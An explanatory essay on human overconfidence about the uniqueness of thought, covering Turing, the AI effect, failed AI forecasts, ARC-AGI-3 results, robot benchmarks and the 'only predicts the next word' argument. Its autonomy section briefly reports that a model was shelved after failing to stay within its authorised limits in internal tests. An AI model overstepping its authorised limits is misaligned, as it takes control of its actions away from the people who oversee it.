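# Human Overconfidence About the Uniqueness of Thought, and Whether a Mind Can Understand Its Equal

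## The two claims and what "understanding" means in them

People have long believed that thinking is unique to humans. The electronic computers of the 1940s raised the question of whether particular machines could think too. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician whose theory of computation underlies the modern computer, tried to explain the belief in human uniqueness as well as dispute it. His 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, *Intelligent Machinery*, includes a passage headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There he observed that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Once we can explain and predict what it does, we feel little temptation to call it intelligent, so two people may disagree about the same machine merely because one of them has worked out its rules.

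The laboratory's director dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it (Copeland, 2004, *The Essential Turing*). He presented the idea to the public in January 1952, in the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?* He said that as soon as people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop regarding the process as thinking and take it for "unimaginative donkey-work". He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". Later writers used the term "AI effect" for a similar habit, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it and the method is known.

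The second claim, about what minds can do, is that no mind can fully understand itself or a system of comparable power, meaning one with about the same memory, speed and range of abilities. This can seem obvious, much as it seems obvious that a box cannot hold another box of its own size. In his writing on computer chess, Turing discussed a similar, glib saying that nobody can program a machine to play better than the programmer does. He compared it to the statement "No animal can swallow an animal heavier than himself" and said that both were, so far as he knew, untrue. He thought people accept them partly because they feel there must be some slick proof and do not like to admit that they cannot see it. Speed alone could make the chess saying false, since a fast machine can look a move further ahead than its programmer. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov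 in 1997, examined some 200 million possible moves a second. Building a better player is not the same as understanding one, so the example does not settle the second claim, but it does suggest that seeming obvious is weak evidence for it.

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) answers nine objections to the idea of thinking machines, and two of them bear on why people reserve thought for themselves. One, which he called "heads in the sand", is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot exist. Turing offered people who felt this way consolation rather than a refutation. He wrote that few people put the objection so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the matter, probably intellectuals most of all, because they value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it.

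The other objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished. She held that the engine could not originate anything. In her words, it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because people who know a fact don't automatically have all its consequences in mind.

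Dread and familiarity are rival explanations of the same belief, and they imply different reactions to a machine whose workings nobody could follow. Someone moved by dread would still deny that the machine thinks, while someone of the kind Turing described in 1948 would be tempted to say that it does.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the two claims yield an argument with five steps.

1. People judge a mind by how well they can follow its workings, and the better they follow them, the less mind they see.
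2. People believe that they understand human thought better than they do.
3. So they wrongly treat human thought as unique.
4. No mind can fully understand itself or an equal.
5. So being able to follow a system is a poor test of its intelligence.

Steps 1 and 2 are psychological claims, so experiments can provide evidence about them. Either could be false even if the other is true. People might judge a machine by how human its conversation sounds, without caring how it works, or they might have a fair idea of how they themselves think. In either case, a theorem would not help the argument.

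Step 3 does not follow from these two claims taken literally. If people see less mind where they can follow the workings, and believe they can follow human thought, they should see little mind in one another. The argument has to distinguish two kinds of following. People learn a machine's mechanism, the adding and comparing, but believe they know their own reasons, for instance that they moved the bishop because a pawn attacked it. They compare the machine's mechanism with their own reasons, find nothing in common, and conclude that only the human is thinking. If they could see their own mechanism, the comparison might come out differently. "Wrongly" applies only to this reasoning, because human thought could still be unique on some other ground.

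The mathematics comes in with step 4. Logicians have proved limits on what programs can predict and prove about themselves. Applying these results to people requires a further premise, that a human mind is in the relevant respects the same kind of system. The theorems don't prove this premise, and it could be false even though they are true. But nobody can simply assume that it is false, either. Turing complained that those who used such theorems to rank people above machines had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect escapes the limits.

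Step 5 is a judgement about evidence, and Turing's remark of 1948 supports it better than the claim that no mind can fully understand its equal does. If that claim were true, anyone who fully understood a system would know that it was not their equal, so understanding a system would be fairly good evidence about it. Turing's remark supports step 5 because learning a machine's rules changes only the observer, so the mere fact of having learned them gives us no new evidence about the machine. The content of the rules may still be strong evidence. A machine that plays back a recording of someone reading a sonnet, one of Turing's own examples, deserves no credit for the poem, but the reason is how the machine works, not our ability to follow its workings.

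Being baffled by a system is no better a guide to whether it is intelligent. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester University, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict its reply to a number they had not tried. Hardly anyone would call the program intelligent just because its replies are hard to predict.

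### Programs, universal computers and neural networks

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Turing explained it by comparing the machine to the clerks who did calculations for a living, the original "computers". A clerk follows a book of rules exactly and does the working on paper, while a machine keeps both the rules and the working in its memory. One instruction might add the number in one memory position to the number in another. Another might make the machine jump to a different instruction if a certain position contains 0, and otherwise continue to the next one. Conditional instructions like this let a machine repeat a sequence until some condition holds.

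A universal computer can do the work of any other digital computer, given the right program, enough storage and enough time. A table can describe any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, by listing the next state for each combination of present state and input. A universal computer can follow that table and so reproduce the machine's behavior. One laptop can therefore serve as a typewriter or a chess opponent with no change to its parts.

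A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another. Copeland explains that in the networks Turing sketched in 1948, each unit received two signals and put out 0 if both were 1, and 1 otherwise. The connections started out random, and a trainer then switched some off and others on until the network did the required task. In later designs, training adjusts the strength of each connection. Nobody writes down the rules by which a trained network works, although an ordinary computer can run the network as a program.

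### Four senses of understanding

Understanding a system may mean having a full description of it, predicting what it does, explaining why it does it, or verifying that its results are right. The chess program that Turing published in 1953, as a set of rules in plain English, is an example of a system that someone can understand in one of these senses but not in another.

The program considers every move open to White and every reply open to Black. From each resulting position it follows only certain further moves, chiefly captures and checkmates, until none is left. It then counts the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10, and divides White's total by Black's. It works back from these ratios on the assumption that White always picks the highest and Black the lowest. If several moves come out equal, it chooses the one that leaves the pieces freest and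 best defended, according to a second table of points. The complete rules take up about two pages. Anyone who has read them practically has the code, since Turing held that a programmer can turn any calculation into a program once somebody has explained it unambiguously. Knowing the rules in this way requires no skill at chess, and it is probably all that most people mean when they say they know how a chess program works.

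Predicting the program's next move takes far more labour. Turing had no computer to run the rules, so he worked out each move himself, which took more than half an hour, according to *Alan Turing plays Garry Kasparov at chess 58 years after his death*, published by the chess software company ChessBase. ChessBase later wrote a program from the rules and compared it with the one game that Turing recorded. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, also from ChessBase, reports that the two differed in ten places, starting with the first move, where the program advanced the king's pawn one square and Turing had advanced it two. The team spent weeks looking for their error and brought in Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, without success. According to Kasparov and Friedel (2017), Donald Michie, a wartime colleague of Turing's, proposed that they debug Turing instead of the program, because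 Turing cared about the general principle, not the details. If Michie was right, Turing got his own program's opening move wrong. The written rules could also be at fault, in which case nobody ever had the full description.

Turing distinguished describing a machine from predicting what it will do. In the BBC discussion, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson took him to be saying that nobody knows the wiring in men. Turing answered that this was not his point, because we do know the wiring of our machines and they still sometimes do things we had not expected. He said we could have predicted these things in principle, but it is usually too much trouble, and anyone who predicted everything a computer was going to do might as well do without it. Someone can also predict a machine's behaviour without fully knowing how it works. Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often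 be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, yet able to some extent to predict how it will behave.

Explaining a move is different from calculating it. On the 22nd move of the recorded game, White's bishop moved to e3. Turing noted that only this or one other bishop move could stop an immediate checkmate by Black's queen. The bishop had been standing on the only square to which the white king could escape. A chess player can see this at once without computing any ratios, while someone else could do all the arithmetic, find the correct move, and never notice the threatened checkmate. Explanations can also be wrong. Turing wrote "Heads in the sand!" beside two of the program's other moves, as though it were avoiding bad news. He was surely joking, and a search that stops after a few moves would be enough to explain such play.

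When a move gives immediate checkmate, one can verify that it wins by going through the opponent's possible replies and finding that none saves the king. Verifying that a move wins is much harder near the start of a game. Turing gave a rule for perfect play that fits in a paragraph: follow every possible continuation to its end, mark the final positions as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards to the current position. The mathematician Max Newman, another of the BBC speakers, estimated that programming this for the Manchester machine would take an hour or two and running it would take thousands of millions of years. So one can have the complete code of a perfect player and explain any move it might make in one sentence (the move leads to a position marked "win"), but still be unable to use the code to predict its first move or check that the move is sound.

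A person can sometimes have all four kinds of understanding at once. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play a king and rook against a lone king. It forced checkmate in a few moves no matter how its human opponent played, and the rules for such an ending are simple enough to write out in full and follow by hand.

Chess programs are not the equals of the people who study them, but the same distinctions apply between equal minds. A mind might store a complete description of its equal but fail to work out the equal's next act in time. It might also check every line of the equal's proof without knowing how anyone found it. Step 4 of the argument, that no mind can fully understand itself or an equal, is therefore at least four claims, some of which may be true and others false.

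## The record of claims about what only humans can do

People who treat human thought as unique often predict that machines will never do certain things, and sometimes a machine later does one of them. Such people were overconfident if they were surer than their evidence allowed, and checking this requires the wording of the prediction, its date and the outcome. Predictions about performance are easier to check than other denials, some of which can't be checked this way at all. John Searle held that a computer could behave just like someone who understands and still understand nothing, and J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from theorems in logic, so no feat by a machine would settle either case.

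### Denials about machines

In 1637 René Descartes accepted that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but he denied that one machine could do everything. He argued that reason works in any situation, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and nobody could in practice supply enough of them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quoted this passage to support his own view and tried to predict where machines would fail.

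Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers could manage simple associations, such as dictionary lookup, and simple formal problems, such as checkers. He put chess and go among the complex formal problems, which he called "amenable to only a small extent". He called everyday activity, including the use of natural language, "totally intractable" for a digital computer. His argument was about how to tell which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, its jockey and its past races, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a person keeps such possibilities at the edge of awareness, while a program must either check every one and never finish, or leave them out and sometimes miss the one that matters, and he concluded that "the boundary is near".

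Dreyfus was right about the chess programs of 1965, none of which could play even at amateur level. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players. Dreyfus's examples of intractable activity included guessing riddles, translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns, and computers now do all of these.

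Dreyfus objected that he had never said a computer would never play chess. This is fair, since he granted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. His admirers also credit him with seeing that nobody would capture everyday skill in hand-written rules. He wrote that people learn such skills from examples, which they follow without appeal to rules, and this is also a good description of how a neural network acquires them. He was less accurate about the machine itself, contending that machines with these abilities "could not be digital computers", whereas today's networks run as programs on digital computers. He also underestimated what search and hand-written rules could do in chess. Deep Blue won mainly by searching very fast through positions and scoring them with rules that its makers had tuned by hand.

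Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a narrower prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He expected that any chess program that could beat anyone would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. The prediction was plainly wrong, but it is weak evidence that Hofstadter was overconfident, because he had labelled it a speculation.

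In a 2023 podcast interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he felt humanity might soon be eclipsed. He added that he had always thought machines could rival people in principle but had supposed this was very far off, so his change of mind was mostly about timing. That same summer he complained in *The Atlantic* that a text that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had written in his voice sounded nothing like him.

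### The precedent of animals

Biologists and anthropologists have long claimed that some abilities are uniquely human. In the mid-twentieth century, many defined humans as the animal that makes tools. In 1960 Jane Goodall, working at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, watched a chimpanzee push grass stems into a termite mound and eat the termites that clung to them. She also saw chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs before using them, which amounts to making a tool. Her sponsor, the palaeontologist Louis Leakey, replied that scientists must now redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. Decades earlier, Wolfgang Köhler had described captive chimpanzees joining sticks together to reach fruit, which was already evidence against the definition.

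The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" in the 1990s for a refusal to see human-like traits in other animals, or animal-like traits in ourselves. He meant it as a counterpart to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits where there are none. He argued that when two closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that their mental processes are similar than to invent a separate explanation for each.

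That argument depends on common descent, and computers share no ancestors with us. A language model also learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it would produce human-sounding sentences whether or not it has anything like a human mind. The animal record therefore supports only the conclusion that people have been too quick to call abilities uniquely human. People have also credited animals with abilities they lacked. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was watching for tiny movements its questioners made unknowingly. When the questioner did not know the answer, the horse usually got it wrong.

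### Forecasts that came too early

Some researchers expected far too much of machines, often by specific dates. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He then made four ten-year forecasts, which Dreyfus reprinted.

| Simon's forecast for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
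| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra; its importance is debatable |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Not by 1967; critics have no agreed standard for deciding when it came true |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs | Has not happened |

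The chess program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus accused the three of keeping quiet about such results while others repeated exaggerated accounts of the program. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties.

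In 1965 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they could not do most of it. Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". A generation is an imprecise deadline, but thirty years later the world's best chess computer could not hold a conversation.

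Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Programs came to match radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular abnormality in a scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since the forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even a program that read scans perfectly would not do the whole job, because radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients.

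The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already explained this kind of error in 1960. He wrote that researchers on machine translation solved many problems in their first year and thought a working system was close, but they had solved only the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Simon extrapolated from early successes in much the same way, while Dreyfus, looking at the same programs a few years later, extrapolated from their failures.

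### What a list of failures leaves out

A longer list of examples would not tell us how often people are wrong. People remember and repeat predictions because they failed. Those who doubted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 were right, and hardly anyone quotes them. Dreyfus himself belongs to this group, since he doubted Simon's forecasts, all of which missed their date.

Events can refute a claim that machines will never do something, but they can never confirm it, so a list of failed denials can only get longer. If a hundred people each name an ability that machines will never have, and machines acquire five of them, the list will have five embarrassing quotations even if the other ninety-five people are right forever. A forecast with a deadline can be judged either way once the deadline passes. Simon's prediction about chess failed in 1967, although a computer later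 did what he described.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to study predictions more systematically by examining 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, regardless of whether they came true. Many forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing, and the experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. This sample is better evidence than a list of famous mistakes, but it still leaves out people who never published their views.

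### Forecasts recorded in advance

A fairer test is to ask a fixed group of people for probabilities before anyone knows the answer. Researchers can then measure calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance will happen about 70% of the time. Neither Dreyfus nor Simon gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

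In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other forecasting questions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its more recent panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. For the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test that uses problems from programming contests, the median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The gap is large, though it is not an exact measure of the error, because the forecast and the score may refer to different sets of problems. These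 experts expected machines to improve but underestimated how fast, which is a milder mistake than claiming that only humans could do the work.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), a paper from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test on which people at first did far better than machines. The test measures how well a system learns something new, using turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, learn how the game responds and plan a series of moves. The games avoid language and outside knowledge. According to the foundation's trials, people can solve every game, though any one person might not solve them all.

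Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the test's creators took this as a sign of how far AI remained from human adaptability. Two later models also scored below 1%, with ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reporting 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

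By July the dispute was about the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes back its moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The low score puzzled OpenAI, which credits the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first. ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison needs a standard set-up with no company-specific settings.

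A common set-up is better for comparing different companies' models. But OpenAI has the stronger argument when a model is being compared with a person, because human players remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

ARC Prize has since published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference is due to the harness, not to progress over time. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and recorded them in its own shorthand, which it used to plan its moves.

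Newer models from three companies have also scored close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* for November list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which agrees with the Provider Adapter result, so the November scores don't show a rise from 62.7%. Not all new models score this high. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released that same month, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test but 2.55% on this one.

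In March there was good evidence that machines could not learn an unfamiliar game as people do, but by September that claim was false. This is still far from showing that machines can do whatever people can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize's organisers point out that the games are closed, deterministic puzzles without the open-ended complexity of the real world.

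### The case for a lasting difference

Defenders of a lasting human difference can accept every result so far and still question how the machines achieved them. Children hear or read fewer than about 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on some 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is more than 100,000 times as much text. Astra's quickness at new games does not remove this difference, because it came from a long and costly training. One reply is that evolution trained the human brain before birth, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, only part of which concerns the brain, so it cannot contain anything like the text that a language model is trained on. People do seem to learn far more from each example. It is less clear whether this makes their thought different in kind, since a slow learner and a fast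 one may end up with the same skill.

The evidence about physical tasks is more recent. In November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot and gave them ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice runs at each. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes. The models could not grasp well, and whenever one put a box on a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms. Most people load a washing machine without thinking, so the models' failure fits Dreyfus's view that everyday skill is harder to program than formal problem-solving.

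This gap may be narrowing too. GPT-6 Astra, the September model, scored 46.1 out of 100 on the robot tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 71.0. Some of the failures may come from the control software. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With better control software and the same model, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

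Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time, so a small difference in error rate can determine whether a system is useful. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts at the robot tasks, and in another trial seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile. People also make mistakes at every step, but they often notice and correct them, and these calculations would not apply to a system that did the same. A defender of human difference therefore needs to show that machines are bad at noticing their own errors, which is a stronger claim than that they make errors.

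Autonomy is perhaps the hardest of these differences to test. People choose what to care about and may pursue it for decades, while a machine works on tasks that others give it. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to discover the goal of each game, but the designers chose that goal. Companies also have reasons to keep their systems from acting independently. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Overstepping instructions is not the same as having a purpose of one's own, but anyone who rests the case on autonomy should say what a machine would have to do to show that it had such a purpose, because otherwise no event could refute this denial either.

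## Whether a machine we can explain can still be thinking

People can also keep denying that a machine thinks after it succeeds at a task, by no longer counting the ability as a sign of thought. Pamela McCorduck described this habit in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes her remark that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told *Wired* in 2002 that once researchers understand a piece of intelligence, people dismiss it as just a computation.

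The best-known statement of this AI effect is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Hofstadter credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler maintained that he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His wording is the one that bears on whether machines think, because it is about intelligence itself. "AI" is partly the name of a research field, and Minsky observed that successful work in the field tends to become a separate discipline. An engineer who says that reading printed text by machine is no longer AI may only mean that other people work on it now.

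McCorduck's chorus of critics doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, either. They may never have thought that checkers took intelligence. A clear case needs one person's opinion from before and after the machine succeeded, and we have this for Hofstadter, whose 1979 prediction tied champion chess to general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think that chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that you can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as you can fly without flapping your wings.

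Changing one's mind like this can be reasonable. Every strong chess player Hofstadter knew of had general intelligence, so it was natural to suppose that strong play required it. A machine that plays superb chess and can do nothing else is a good reason to give up that assumption. His change of mind would be a bias if he had learned only that somebody understood the machine's method.

### Deep Blue and brute force

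Kasparov considered two moves a second, a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's rate, according to publicity for their 1997 match cited by Tech Monitor. A commentary from that year, now on the Washington Examiner's website, concluded that such "brute force" calculation was not artificial intelligence, which would have required a machine to emulate human thinking. Simon had taken a different view in 1996, telling a reporter in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review that Deep Blue had to count as a thinker because it combined calculation with selectivity, a sense of where to look for an answer.

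John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, disliked the AI effect. People often credit him with the complaint that as soon as a program works, nobody calls it AI any more. But he thought Deep Blue deserved much of the criticism. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that needing millions of times as much computing as a human player was a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if scientists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, learning something about genetics but mainly producing very fast flies.

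McCarthy listed three things human players do that tournament programs had given up or never done. People look only at promising moves. They notice when a move resembles one that failed in a similar position, whereas programs rejected the same bad move millions of times. They also divide the board into regions, think about each more or less separately, and then consider how the regions affect one another. He argued that on a chessboard 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, but programs built on the principles of the time could not search deeply. The arithmetic supports him, since looking four moves ahead means checking about 2.6 million sequences when each turn offers about 40 moves, and about 17 billion when it offers the 361 that go allows at the start.

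Someone can make this criticism and still dislike the AI effect. McCarthy objected that Deep Blue's method would fail on problems only somewhat different from chess, not that its makers could explain it. Anyone could test his objection by trying the method on a wider board.

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, also denied that the machine was intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the usual argument that Deep Blue searches "blindly" and understands nothing. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it into smaller steps that are not intelligent, and that those steps will look just as blind. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. He is unaware of the comparisons, so the right move "just occurs"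 to him and we call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it plod through all 10,000.

McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter used the same comparison to opposite effect, because he treated thinking as one way of getting a result, like flapping, while McDermott treated it as the result, like flying. They disagreed about what the word "thinking" means, so knowing more about Deep Blue would not settle which of them was right.

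### What "only" means

The argument that McDermott rejected has a simple form:

1. The process is only P.
2. Nothing that is only P thinks.
3. So the process does not think.

P may be searching, doing arithmetic or following rules. The conclusion that the machine isn't thinking follows if "only" means the same thing in both premises, but it usually doesn't. If "only" means that every step is of kind P, the first premise, that the machine only does P, is true of Deep Blue, which only moves, adds and compares numbers. But then the second premise, that whatever only does P isn't thinking, needs support, because a long series of steps may add up to something that no single step does. If "only" means that no richer description is true, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is false, because Deep Blue also defends its king.

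Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the classic defence of the second premise in 1714. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged so that they could walk around inside it as in a mill. He wrote that they would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that would explain a perception.

The standard reply to Leibniz's mill argument is to imagine walking through an enlarged brain instead. A visitor would find cells exchanging chemicals and electrical pulses, and nothing that looked like a thought. If the mill proves that machines don't think, the enlarged brain proves that people don't think with their brains. Leibniz would have accepted this. He held that no arrangement of matter perceives anything, and that perception belongs to a simple substance with no parts. So the reply refutes anyone who uses his argument against computers while believing that brains think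 by physical means, but it doesn't refute Leibniz himself.

Someone who walks through a machine and looks at its parts can also miss what the machine is doing. A visitor to an enlarged Deep Blue would see voltages changing but would not see that it was defending its king. Leibniz could answer that someone who knew the rules of chess and the design of the machine could work out why those voltages amount to a defence, while nobody can work out from the motion of parts why anything should feel like something. This is a serious point about conscious experience, but it is much weaker when applied to abilities such as planning or solving problems, because explanations of this kind do exist for them.

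### "It only predicts the next word"

People now make the argument about language models, with next-word prediction as P. In training, a model receives a passage such as "The cat is on the", gives every possible next token a probability, and has its connections adjusted slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. After billions of such adjustments, it can write by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Many people conclude that it only predicts the next word and therefore can't understand or reason.

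In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system lacks an ability merely because its workings can be described in low-level terms. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They ask instead whether the low-level operations, suitably organised, carry out the same process as a mind when both are described at the right level of abstraction.

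"Predicting the next word" describes what the training rewards and what form the output takes, but not how the network arrives at its prediction. A model that continues "17 times 24 is" with "408" may have memorised that line or may have multiplied the numbers, and the description fits both. Grzankowski (2024) similarly argues in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that next-token prediction alone doesn't clearly answer ordinary questions about particular outputs. The description is also incomplete for most chatbots. Developers train them further on people's rankings of their answers, so their replies are not simply the most likely continuations.

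Millière and Buckner allow that the argument would become valid if someone showed that a system of this kind is inherently incapable of the ability in question. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) shows what such evidence might look like. The researchers gave a model a diagram with several paths leading out from one starting point and had it write down the path to a given goal. In training, the model saw the correct earlier steps each time it predicted the next one. Every step after the first is obvious once the right path has been started, so the model learned to follow a path but not to choose one. In the test, it picked its first step more or less at random.

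This is a real failure, and the researchers traced it to the training method rather than to the type of network. It counts against models trained that way when the first step of a problem is the hard one. It does not show that anything that produces one word at a time is incapable of planning, since people also speak one word at a time.

### Block's machine

The best argument that a machine's workings do matter comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Only so much can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt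 Bertha would say.

The machine is very simple. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out the fourth sentence. It can carry on like this for the full hour, whatever the judge says, and each of its replies will make sense. Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it has only looked up a pun that one of the programmers thought of.

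No one could build the machine. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn, fifty turns would allow 10⁵⁰ conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences in the hour. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles. He also described a smaller version that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's fifty sentences then vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

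Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to give sensible replies. His objection works against that definition, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it, but it has little force against using conversation as evidence about machines that exist. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and reports in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

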